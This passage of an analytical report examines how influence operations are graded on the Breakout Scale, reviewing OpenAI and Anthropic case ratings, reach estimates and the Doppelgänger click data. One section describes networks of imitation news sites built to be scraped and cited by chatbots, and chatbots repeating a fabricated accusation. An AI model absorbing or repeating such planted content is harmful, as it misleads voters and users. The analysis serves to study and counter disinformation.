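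OpenAI mentions "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences" but doesn't give an example. Its investigators may well have seen examples and chosen not to publish them. Without published examples, an outside analyst could defend a Category Two rating more easily than a Category Three.

Some evidence also supports a higher grade. Šlerka wrote in October that the index and several of the institute's studies had reached reputable media outlets and academic texts. One newspaper article that relied on the index would justify Category Four. To confirm the grade, an analyst would need to check when the article appeared, whether the journalist had any connection to the operators, and whether the article repeated the institute's claims or only mentioned the institute. Academic citations are harder to grade because the scale has no category for scholarly journals, which are neither social media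 nor mainstream press.

*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a statement the institute issued after Le Monde reported OpenAI's findings. In it, the institute argued that third parties who use or cite the index are not thereby cooperating with the institute. That is true, and such a citation would count as a breakout because the third party isn't cooperating with the institute. However, the statement doesn't establish that anyone had cited the index.

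Several other features of the case look like breakouts but aren't. The institute listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. If either had repeated its message, the operation would have reached Category Five, but the list isn't evidence that either did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the list included at least three of the council's own current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute, and that UNICEF denied being its partner. The institute's content also appeared on websites with names resembling Forbes and Rolling Stone, but these were imitations, so they don't count as mainstream coverage.

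Le Monde published a story about the operation on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Because hostile coverage counts, a literal reading of the scale would move the operation to Category Four as soon as the newspaper described the index, even though the investigators had caused the coverage. It makes more sense to grade an operation as it stood just before its exposure and to record later coverage separately.

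In the Czech original of his article, Šlerka writes that the institute's domain dates from 22 February 2025, that the site was still an empty holding page in July, and that the institute became really active only in late summer. Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing in a web archive from before October 2025. The operation therefore had about a year to find an audience, which makes its low view counts stronger evidence of limited reach than they would be after a month.

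OpenAI's grade may also cover only part of the operation. *Mapování infrastruktury ovlivňování spojené s Ruskem, která stojí za "Mezinárodním Burkeho institutem"*, published by the Czech news site Britské listy on 1 December 2026, describes an investigation by CRC analysts that found long-running infrastructure behind the institute. If that infrastructure includes accounts or websites that OpenAI hadn't seen in August, someone will have to check those for insertion points and breakouts too.

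In December 2024, staff at the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American and European sanctions for influence operations, wrote a plan, later leaked, for a think tank in Israel. The think tank would send its findings to leading Western media and produce material that other publications could cite. Šlerka found no proof that the agency runs the Burke Institute and no overlap in their technical infrastructure. But if the institute's operators had a similar plan, low numbers on social media would be a poor measure of whether it worked, and searching newspapers and journals would be more informative than counting followers again.

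### What a category can hide

The Breakout Scale is ordinal: its categories are ranked, but the distances between them aren't fixed. The gap between Categories One and Two may be much smaller than the gap between Five and Six, so an average of several grades has no meaning. Suppose one company reports four operations in Categories One, One, One and Five, and another reports four in Category Two. Both average 2, but only the first company found an operation whose content a celebrity had repeated. It is better to give the number of operations in each category. The scale also has no units for dividing a category, so the "lower end" of Category Three is OpenAI's own refinement.

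The categories also don't measure size. In a footnote, Nimmo cites a pro-Trump Facebook network run by a Ukrainian man as an example of the political spam that often falls into Category One. The original news report called the network massive, based on its total engagement, but it existed only on Facebook and seemed to engage one community, "albeit a large one". A much smaller operation could reach Category Three if a few dozen real people on each of three platforms passed on its posts. The scale corrects for impressive totals, as intended, but a reader who sees only the two grades would probably guess wrongly which operation had more readers.

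There is also no rule for how many people it takes to make a breakout. When Nimmo put Spamouflage in Category Two, he wrote that no evidence had surfaced of "substantial numbers" of genuine users reacting to it, but he didn't say how many would be substantial. He doesn't define where one community ends and another begins, either. Two careful analysts could look at the same 40 genuine reposts and choose different categories. If they publish the reposts they relied on, readers can at least see where they disagree.

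His definition of mainstream media has aged less well. He limits Category Four to outlets that don't mainly produce online content, and counts only their main form of publication. A newspaper therefore qualifies if it quotes a tweet in an article, but not if it only shares the tweet from its own account. Read strictly, the definition excludes online-only news outlets, however many readers they have. Nimmo applied it more loosely, since one of his examples is a short article on the lifestyle website Brit + Co about a tweet from an Internet Research Agency persona. Analysts today would do better to ask whether an outlet has independent editors and a general audience.

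#### Calls for violence

An operation that calls for violence goes in Category Six, even if nobody responds. Nimmo's rule is to treat any such call as an imminent threat until proven otherwise, which seems right when people might soon be killed. For example, an investigator who found the invitation to the 2016 Houston rallies beforehand would have seen that Russian operators were bringing two hostile groups together and encouraging one of them to carry guns.

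The rule is a poor measure of what happened. The Houston rallies were small and ended without injuries, and the press reported a single arrest, of a woman who didn't move aside for a police car. Nimmo allows analysts to downgrade a threat in retrospect, but he doesn't give a procedure for choosing the new category. An analyst could still keep the rallies in Category Six, because it also covers "some other form of concrete action" and about 70 people turned up.

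As a result, Category Six can cover both a party leader's resignation and an ignored threat from an account with 12 followers. Anyone who reports a Category Six should say which condition the operation met and whether the grade was assigned before or after the event.

#### False breakouts

Operators can make it look as though outsiders have picked up their content. Meta describes a network linked to the Social Design Agency whose fake accounts promoted "Pulse NWS Media" and other brands posing as local news outlets. An analyst who mistook one of these brands for a real newspaper would put the operation in Category Four, even though the operators had only added another insertion point.

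A paid article is less clear-cut. Another Russian network in Meta's report placed an article praising Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on Wall Street Publication, a site that publishes articles for money, and then bought advertisements for the article. The site's owners may have had no other link to Russia, but they carried the article because somebody paid them, so its appearance there doesn't show that it was spreading. The network also advertised genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Dmitriev, but nothing in Meta's account suggests that the operation had prompted them. For Category Four, then, an analyst has to show that independent editors chose to publish something that came from the operation.

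State media raise a similar difficulty. In April 2017 the Russian state television channel Zvezda broadcast a false claim that a Russian aircraft had disabled an American warship by jamming its electronics. Zvezda based the report on an online article by a pro-Kremlin writer, and Nimmo counts the broadcast as a breakout from online to traditional media. This is correct if the writer was acting alone. If the state was behind both the article and the broadcast, it was using two of its own outlets, and the broadcast was not a breakout.

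Operators can also fake a breakout within a platform. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an Israeli network that probably worked for several clients. The network included clusters of automated accounts that used AI to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts, a method the operators called "Mother-Child". Because the comments fit each post, an outsider reading them has little chance of telling fake interest from real. The platform has a better chance because it can look at how the accounts behave and who controls them.

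### Operations that don't need a large audience

Some operations try to win the confidence of a small group. Suppose a fake nurse joins a Facebook group of 300 activists, chats with them for a year, becomes a moderator and talks the group out of a protest. Until the group cancels the protest, the operation stays within one community on one platform, so it falls in Category One with the 15,000 tweets about Polish protesters that nobody picked up. Afterwards it might qualify for Category Six, but only if someone learned why the group had changed its plans.

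Real operators have tried something close to this. Meta found an Iranian network that posed as researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates in African countries and posted in local activists' Facebook groups. Its operators added activist symbols to pictures of local people and used them. Anthropic encountered the problem in April 2025, when it reported an operation that ran fake political personas for paying clients. Anthropic called for new frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration" to use alongside the Breakout Scale.

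For a persona of this kind, an analyst could record how long it had been in the group, how many members talked to it repeatedly, whether it gained any authority, such as a moderator's powers, and whether anyone did what it asked. AI could plausibly help run such a persona, since keeping up a year of conversation with 300 people takes a lot of labour.

Approaches to officials are even harder to grade. WatchDog.MD's *Externally Facing Influence Campaigns* uses the term "grasstops" for operations aimed at policymakers, think tanks, journalists and academics rather than the grassroots public. It presents four cases in which Russian-linked actors tried to shape American and European views of Moldova during its 2024 and 2025 elections. In some, organisations linked to the fugitive Moldovan businessman Ilan Shor presented themselves as pro-European defenders of human rights.

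Operators who target parliamentary aides may approach 20, meet 6 and count that as a success, even if nobody else visits their website. The Breakout Scale allows for individuals as insertion points, and the operation would reach Category Six if it led to a change of policy. But the intermediate steps happen in private emails and meetings, so there may be no public sign of progress before the policy changes. If the aides' employer changes position and never explains why, the operation will stay in the lowest category permanently. A better record would count the people approached, the replies, the meetings and any action that followed. Investigators can usually get those numbers only from the people approached or from the operators' own papers.

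#### Chatbot answers

An AI system can now spread an operation's content by repeating it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt writes that the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a history of fake whistleblower videos.

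The next morning NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention it. Brandt attributes this kind of error to a "data void", a period in which a new claim is online but reliable reporting about it isn't. She also notes that Storm-1516 may not have been trying to reach the chatbots.

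The chatbots meet part of the definition of a breakout, since systems that the operators didn't control passed on the claim. But the category is unclear, because Nimmo's 2020 paper has no rule for chatbot answers. If an analyst treats Gemini and Copilot as additional platforms, the answers are evidence for Category Three. If the analyst treats them as media, because people consult them for news, the answers suggest Category Four. An analyst who thinks a breakout needs a human carrier would disregard the answers and grade the video on its spread among people.

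It is also hard to know how many people received the false answer. A social media post is public and shows a view count, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person and may answer the next person differently. NewsGuard's tests show that the systems would repeat the claim when asked, but only Google and Microsoft could find out how many voters had asked.

Other operators apparently write for chatbots on purpose. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of imitation local news sites, with names like "Wolverine State Report", that the Israeli security company VisionHeight discovered before the midterm elections. The company first counted 37 websites in six states and later found that the operation covered at least 14. The pages repeat statements such as "Candidate X is the stronger choice" hundreds of times, each time for a different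 political issue. Few people would read them for long, but the sites specifically allow access to the programs that American AI companies use to collect web pages. VisionHeight found that Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited one of the sites as its first source for an answer.

If nobody visits these sites, a conventional analysis would find no audience and no breakout. The citation in Perplexity is the only sign that the content spread beyond them. An analyst could look for further spread by asking several chatbots the same questions every day and recording how often the answers cite the sites or repeat their wording. For comparison, the analyst could also ask about similar races that the network ignored. Each answer would need an exact date and time, because answers can change within hours once reliable reporting appears. The results would show how widely the content had spread among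 chatbots, but not how many people saw it.

### Other frameworks

EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares six ways of assessing disinformation. Its central distinction is between potential impact, which an analyst infers from online traces such as shares and spread across platforms, and effective impact, the changes in attitudes or actions that the content caused. It finds that most frameworks do not clearly separate the two. The Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index are the only ones in the comparison with clear instructions, including indicators, scores and thresholds.

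The table compares them with the Response-Impact Framework, also from EU DisinfoLab, and the framework in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

| Framework | Inputs | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout Scale | Platforms, communities, media coverage, public figures, policy responses, calls for violence | One of six categories for an operation | Ignores audience size and misses quiet operations |
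| Impact-Risk Index | Views, engagement, languages, formats, media coverage, who spread it, calls to action, offline effects | A risk score for a single hoax | Depends heavily on online metrics, which fake accounts can inflate |
| Response-Impact Framework | Reduced amplification, public awareness, attribution, action taken, resilience | An assessment of countermeasures | Doesn't grade the operation itself and leaves the method largely to the user |
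| 2026 toolkit | Individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, information inside models | A measure of impact for a wider range of operations | The abstract gives no indicators or scoring rules |

The Impact-Risk Index helps measure size, which the Breakout Scale leaves out. An analyst applying it to the Talarico video would consider the 850,000 views, the video format and any well-known accounts that shared it. The latest version also covers how AI can help a hoax spread, for instance through machine translation, undisclosed AI personas or automatic replies that encourage engagement. But the index assesses one hoax at a time. The Burke Institute published dozens of articles and country reports, and nobody would call most of them hoaxes individually, since many were genuine research under the wrong name. An analyst could score each one as low risk and miss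 the institute's purpose.

The Response-Impact Framework instead assesses whether defenders did any good. An analyst applying it to the Talarico case would look at X's suspension of the account after a day and at whether later warnings reached the people who had seen the video. This matters for interpreting a breakout grade, because an operation may be in a low category only because a platform acted quickly.

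The 2026 toolkit is the closest match for operations that the Breakout Scale handles badly. According to its abstract, the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but is limited where wide exposure isn't necessary. "Information inherent to models" seems to refer to what a chatbot has absorbed, which would include propaganda in its training data, and "community integration" would cover the fake nurse. The abstract also mentions case studies in which the new framework measures impact accurately and the Breakout Scale doesn't. But it doesn't explain how to measure the impact of a year of friendly conversation or a biased chatbot answer, so the abstract alone isn't enough to regrade the Burke Institute.

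## Reading the impact ratings AI companies have published

OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, described five and rated none above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. All five mixed AI-generated material with other content. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, as saying that AI helped such groups write more and translate better, but that they still faced the problem of distribution, which meant getting content in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

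In October 2024, OpenAI gave Stop News, a Russian operation that used imitation news sites, an impact rating of Category Three (OpenAI, *Operation “Stop News”*, 2025). It gave its first Category Five in October 2026, by which time it had exposed 30 covert influence operations. Johnson notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) that few of OpenAI's cases rate above Category Two.

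The table gives the ratings from three 2026 OpenAI reports and for all nine influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. OpenAI also published the June case separately as *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). Anthropic put one case in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four, and left one unrated.

| Operation | Rater and date | Category | Evidence of spread | Main use of the model |
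|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | OpenAI, June | One | Posts on X only, with little or no engagement | Short comments and cartoons |
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | OpenAI, June | Two, by one press account | Little attention outside its own network | Posts, and code to automate accounts |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | OpenAI, August | Three, lower end | Several platforms, some signs of real audiences | Posts promoting a website |
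| Dark Clark (Russia) | OpenAI, October | Five | Press stories, fact-checks, official denials | Internal reports, some fake documents and audio scripts |
| Bogus Bylines, articles (Iran) | OpenAI, October | Four | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Polishing articles, pitching to editors |
| Bogus Bylines, comments (Iran) | OpenAI, October | Two | Few likes, views or replies | Batches of comments |
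| Pro-government tweets (Kenya) | Anthropic, September | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | Tweets in batches of 50 |
| LKM Company, the French advertising agency | Anthropic, September | Two | Its own sites and accounts | Writing and rewriting news articles |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia (Turkey) | Anthropic, September | Two | Several platforms, no breakout | Software for voter targeting and fake accounts |
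| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Anthropic, September | Two | Its own media and amplifier accounts | Impersonation, personas, profiles of targets |
| Three state institutions (Iran) | Anthropic, September | Three | Friendly channels on several platforms | Plans, manuals and content in six languages |
| Pro-Awami League fake news (Bangladesh) | Anthropic, September | Three | Matching videos on several channels | Headlines, false stories, image prompts |
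| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (UAE) | Anthropic, September | Three | Activity on several platforms | Testimony, briefings, dossiers |
| Radio Lengo Songo (Central African Republic) | Anthropic, September | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets | Scripts, posts, staff contracts |
| Russian state-media desks | Anthropic, September | None | Matching posts and one confirmed broadcast | Articles, captions, voiceover scripts |

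The impact rating for Data Center Bandwagon, an operation whose fake accounts posed as Americans in the debate over data centres, is uncertain. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI rated one of its two June cases a 1 and the other a 2, which would mean this operation received the 2. Other outlets reported that both received a 1.

### Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that worked on Latin America. Their main aim seemed to be damaging Ukraine's reputation there, but they also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI called the operation Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", an invented person who fronted the Social Research Center. In public the centre studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that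 used ChatGPT*). It employed real people, who apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they worked for Russians. OpenAI worked out who was in charge from the operators' reports, which discussed wage scales, hiring and firing.

Several fakes that OpenAI connects with the group drew a public response. In March, Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The group also spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another fake recording, during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

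Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) recounts another episode from the operators' own reports. They claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools from a fake address in the name of Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory still divides Ukrainians and Poles. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

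Anyone can check that the press stories, fact-checks and denials exist, but they don't show who was behind the fakes. To establish that, an analyst depends on what the operators typed into ChatGPT. The link is strong if they had the model write a script and a recording of that script later circulated, because OpenAI can compare the two. The link is weaker for the email to the schools, because an employee who wanted to impress a superior could have read about the school events in a newspaper and claimed credit for them. OpenAI found that these operators did take credit for events they had nothing to do with. A progress report that described the email before the first press story appeared would be much better evidence than one written afterwards.

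OpenAI says the operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and that in most cases it didn't see them use it to create campaign content. Most of the centre's publications seem to be its employees' own research. The campaign content that OpenAI did see ChatGPT create consisted of fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) also mentions translating and editing. These exceptions may matter more than their number suggests, because fake recordings were among the items that caused trouble. If ChatGPT wrote the script for the water company clip, that request had more effect in Bolivia than the progress reports did.

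A Category Five requires a celebrity or politician to repeat the operation's message. The most obvious candidate is the Polish politician, whose reaction was part of the episode with the weakest link to the operators. Without it, the rating would depend on the official denials. That is defensible if hostile attention from politicians counts as hostile press coverage does, since a government has to repeat a rumour to deny it. Lautman also writes that the operators tricked schools into holding the events, and if schools did so because of the email, that kind of concrete action would justify a Category Six. An outside analyst could therefore argue for Five or Six if the operators sent the email, and for Four or Five if they didn't.

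### Bogus Bylines

OpenAI announced the Iranian operation on the same day. The operators invented at least seven journalists and used their names to offer English-language publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. It thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but couldn't identify them.

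ChatGPT contributed much more to the content here than in Dark Clark. The operators used it to improve long articles in English, write the emails to editors, draft internal reports and produce batches of comments in English and Persian. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

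The evidence of spread is also better, because anyone can check published articles without relying on the operators' word. But the total of almost 100 articles includes syndicated copies, so it isn't a count of pitches that editors accepted. Some outlets may also have run the articles without an editor approving them. NPR identified two places that carried the articles, the British-based Middle East Monitor and the community section of the American site Daily Kos. Daily Kos's staff don't review community posts before publication, so a post there is only an insertion point, like a post on Facebook.

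A Category Four rating is reasonable for the rest if independent editors chose to publish the articles. OpenAI describes the publishers as small to medium online outlets, so it seems to have set aside Nimmo's restriction on online media.

OpenAI rated the articles and the comments separately. A single rating of Four for the whole operation would have hidden the failure of the comments. It is unclear how many people read even the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but Johnson reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

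### Where the ratings depart from the scale

OpenAI's Category One rating for Tech and Tariffs is easy to check. The operators had ChatGPT write comments and draw cartoons about American trade policy, which fake accounts posted on X. OpenAI found activity on one platform and no breakout, as Category One requires. It also found apparently related accounts falsely claiming that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI chose the lowest category even though the campaign appeared to target the company itself.

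Several of Anthropic's ratings are harder to reconcile with the scale. In Bangladesh, one man used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request stories from Claude in fixed batches. He rotated through 29 accounts and generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in favour of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. He intended them for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok aimed at rural supporters who could barely read. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels across the three platforms but no evidence that the content reached an audience beyond those accounts. Nimmo's definition places activity on several platforms without a breakout in Category Two. Anthropic's rating would be correct only if people unconnected to the operator ran some of the channels, and Anthropic couldn't identify all of them.

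The UAE operation's rating has the same problem. Its operator, whom Anthropic links with high confidence to UAE government officials, managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Anthropic says it assigned Category Three because the activity ran "across several social media platforms", which again is only enough for Category Two. Anthropic adds that a higher category would need evidence of broad public attention or policy impact, so it may have been reading the scale as a measure of general exposure.

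The operator also ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic lists testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its summary of trends, but writes in its entry on the case that it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. Even proof of delivery would not settle the rating, because the two speakers may have worked with the operator. In that case, the council was another insertion point, and a breakout would require someone else, such as a national delegate, to repeat what they said.

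Anthropic's remaining Category Three rating depends on whether the channels that shared the content were independent of the operators. The three Iranian institutions had Claude write campaign plans, manuals and posts, and Anthropic saw channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards share the content. If those channels chose to share it, that was a breakout, but sharing that the operators paid for doesn't count. One of the institutions ran paid campaigns across more than 100 channels, including some tied to the Guards.

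According to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI did take signs of breakout into account when it rated the Burke Institute a Three in August. Pooling the two companies' Threes would therefore combine operations that may have found a real audience with operations that apparently hadn't.

The Category Four rating for the Radio Lengo Songo operation raises a similar question. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts for the station. According to the All Eyes on Wagner project, the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. The operator also used Claude to write the station's employment contracts and score its staff. The station therefore counts as one of the operation's own outlets. Anthropic treated the Iranian opposition network's television and radio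 services as the network's own outlets too, and rated that network Category Two. The operator in Bangui also got material onto the national broadcaster, but did so by offering places on a Russian training course for journalists in exchange for airtime. The Category Four rating therefore depends on whether the local news outlets that carried the content were independent.

An analyst who applied Nimmo's wording strictly would agree with four to six of Anthropic's eight ratings, depending on the facts about the Iranian channels and the Central African outlets. Anthropic placed four of the eight cases in Category Three or higher. Moving only the Bangladesh and UAE cases to Category Two would reduce that number to two.

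Nobody seems to have measured how often two companies give the same operation the same rating. The Kenyan operator would be a good first case, because OpenAI had found him on its own service before it tipped off Anthropic. The companies could also exchange case files with the ratings removed, rate each other's cases and publish how often they agree.

A correct rating can still be a poor summary of an operation. The opposition network, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and hold political conversations in his name with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they weren't talking to him. The network also built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran and sent a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Category Two is the right rating for the network's public content, but it doesn't reflect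 the danger to people in Iran who might confide in someone impersonating an activist.

### The advantage of existing outlets

Both companies report that operations reach more people when they use media that already have an audience. In OpenAI's set of 30 operations, those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic says the widest authentic reach in its nine cases came through state media, including FM, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television.

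Part of this pattern follows from the scale itself. An operation that gets into the mainstream press is in Category Four by definition, so media placement would rate higher than fake accounts even if hardly anyone read the articles. Testing the claim requires audience figures, which are limited. Bogus Bylines gives the fairest comparison because the same people used the same model for both methods. Their articles appeared in outlets with large followings, but neither the articles nor the comments drew much visible response.

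The case of the Russian state-media desks shows the same difficulty. Four people used Claude to produce material for outlets such as Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election. Anthropic confirmed that at least one piece of Claude's work was broadcast, but it couldn't tell what share of the outlets' output passed through the model. It didn't rate the case or explain why. The scale fits this case poorly because it tracks how content moves from a small community towards the mass media, and this content started in the mass media. Applied literally, the scale would rate it a Four for appearing on television, even though nobody outside the Russian state had to pick it up.

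The two companies' highest-rated operations may also belong to one organisation. Anthropic linked the operator in Bangui to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly controlled since late 2023. OpenAI didn't attribute Dark Clark to anyone, but Antoniuk reports evidence of connections to the same group, and the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. If both operations belong to Politology, they are better evidence of what an experienced organisation with staff and local contacts can do than of what AI does for an ordinary propagandist. OpenAI was struck by how closely the two October operations resembled complex ones from before AI.

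### What the ratings can support

The ratings show that people using AI models can run operations that get into real news outlets and force governments to respond, since one confirmed case is enough to establish this. They can't show what share of AI-assisted operations succeed, because the companies see only some operations and chose which of those to publish.

The published ratings are also weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI's highest published rating rose from Two in May 2024 to Three that October and Five in October 2026, but a record high can never fall. If every operation had the same one-in-15 chance of reaching Category Four or higher, which matches two cases in 30, there would be a 71% chance that the first five all fell short and a 14% chance that the first 28 did. The late arrival of the high ratings hints at a change, but chance could also explain it.

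Low ratings need similar care. A Category One rating means that nobody observed the Kenyan tweets spreading to a new audience. Real people may still have read them without reposting, so the rating doesn't establish Anthropic's claim that the tweets failed "to reach or influence any real people".

A rating also depends on what the operators used the model for. Operators who use it for progress reports give investigators leads to check, but an operator who asks only for 50 tweets reveals nothing about what he does elsewhere. If he also emails a forged letter to a newspaper without mentioning it to the model, the company's rating will cover only the tweets.

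## Measuring how many real people an operation reached

A breakout rating records where an operation's content spread. No public counter shows how many real people saw it there (its authentic reach), so analysts have to estimate that number from measures of other things.

| Measure | What it counts | Why it differs from people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Items the operators published | Possibly nobody saw them |
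| Followers | Accounts that subscribed | Some are fake, and real followers miss many posts |
| Impressions | Times a platform displayed the content | One person can account for hundreds |
| Views | Displays or plays that meet a platform's own rule for a view | Rules differ, and repeat and automated views may count |
| Clicks | Times somebody opened a link | Leaves out people who read only the headline |
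| Engagements | Likes, comments and shares | Operators can fake them, and most real readers do nothing |
| People exposed | Different people who had the content in front of them | Usually an estimate, and some of them didn't notice it |

In 2017 Twitter estimated that accounts possibly linked to Russia had generated around 288 million impressions, according to VICE News' *Facebook and Twitter reveal Russian meddling was worse than once thought*. That total could mean about 29 million people saw ten of the tweets each, or 288,000 people saw a thousand each.

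### What the 126 million figure leaves out

Facebook's best-known estimate from the same year does refer to people. Its general counsel, Colin Stretch, told the US Senate that about 126 million people may have received content from the Internet Research Agency. PBS reported that the agency's 120 pages had posted about 80,000 items between January 2015 and August 2017, and that Facebook had delivered these directly to roughly 29 million people. Facebook thought the other 97 million, more than three quarters of the total, might have received a post because other users had passed it on.

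Facebook counted people as having received a post if it had placed one in their News Feed. The company did not know how many of the 126 million saw a post, scrolled past it, or hadn't logged in that day (WTVR, 2017). When a senator asked whether Facebook could notify these people, Stretch wasn't sure that it could identify them. He explained that the estimates came from modelling, not actual counts (Fortune, 2017).

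The figure also counts a person who received one post in 32 months the same as a person who received hundreds. In testimony quoted by Refinery29 (2017), Stretch said the agency's posts made up about one in 23,000 items in the News Feed. At that rate, somebody who scrolled past 200 items a day would have seen one about every 115 days. This is an average, and the posts were probably much more common in the feeds of people who followed the agency's pages.

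The period ran nine months past the November 2016 election, so some people may have received their first post too late for it to affect their vote. Facebook also estimated that up to 20 million people could have received the agency's posts on Instagram, but an analyst can't add the two numbers because many people use both services.

The 126 million figure therefore estimates how many people could have seen at least one post on Facebook. It isn't evidence that 126 million people read Russian propaganda before they voted.

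### From views to people

Suppose an operation's posts have 2,000,000 views. An analyst estimates that 25% of the views came from real accounts, that each real person viewed the posts five times on average, and that 40% of these people belong to the electorate the operators wanted to influence.

2,000,000 × 0.25 ÷ 5 × 0.40 = 40,000 people

The real accounts supplied 500,000 views, which came from 100,000 people, 40,000 of whom could vote in the election. The number of eligible voters reached was therefore 2% of the displayed view count.

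The share of views from real accounts is usually the least certain factor. A platform can estimate it from login records, devices and account behavior, though it will miss the best fakes. Outsiders can't see who viewed a post, so they examine the accounts that liked or shared it. This can make the audience look more fake than it was, because operators often use fake accounts to like and share. If the operators bought automated views, the audience can instead look more real than it was.

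General beliefs about bots are a poor substitute for an estimate. After strikes on data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting parties such as Germany's AfD had gone silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline.

The share also varies from post to post. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026) analysed 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns and found that the campaigns' own accounts supplied 0.10% to 5.31% of the reach of the most successful content. A failed post may have had almost no viewers except the operators' fake accounts, so applying the same 25% to every post will overestimate the audience for failures and underestimate it for the few successes.

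Views per person is easier for a platform to measure, because it can count the different accounts that saw at least one post. Outsiders need a panel of volunteers who let researchers record their feeds, or they must assume a range. Five views per person would be high for a single post but may be low for a campaign that posts every day for a year. The average must also come from real accounts alone. Suppose the fake views in the example came from 30,000 accounts that viewed the posts 50 times each. The average over all accounts, real and fake, would then be about 15 views. Dividing the 500,000 real views by 15 would give about 32,500 people, about a third of the correct number.

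Platforms can use location and stated age to estimate what share of the people reached belong to the target electorate, while outsiders can use language, profiles and surveys of who uses the service. Neither sees citizenship or voter registration. The resulting error may be small for a national election when the content is in a language few foreigners read, but it could be large for a single district or for posts in English.

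The estimate is better given as a range. Suppose the analyst thinks the real share lies between 10% and 50%, views per person between 2 and 10, and the electorate share between 20% and 60%. Combining the values that produce the lowest and highest results gives a range of 4,000 to 300,000 people. The three errors are unlikely to all shift the result in the same direction, and if they are independent, a reasonable 90% range is about 10,000 to 120,000. The analyst can say with some confidence that the operation reached far fewer than 2,000,000 voters, but not that it reached 40,000.

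Investigators occasionally obtain a better count. Since 2022, a Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger has copied news websites such as Der Spiegel and The Washington Post, planted false stories on the copies, and posted links to them on Facebook and X. BayLfV's *Doppelgänger*, a summary by Bavaria's domestic intelligence agency, describes a server in Germany that every click passed through. The operators had set it to check details such as language settings and location, then show the stories to "people" and nothing to "bots". This filtering was meant to keep out unwanted visitors, but it also removed much of the automated traffic from the operators' own statistics.

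The server recorded its highest traffic in January 2024, with almost 160,000 clicks through Facebook and X. Traffic from Facebook then collapsed. The Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelgänger, distributed around 40,000 pieces of content between January and April 2024, according to Linna (2025). If traffic had stayed at its peak for all four months, each piece would have received about 16 clicks on average, or about 640,000 in total. The comparison is rough because some pieces may not have contained a link and the server was only part of the campaign's infrastructure. The clicks were also spread over at least five target countries, and some probably came from researchers.

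### Operators' claims of success

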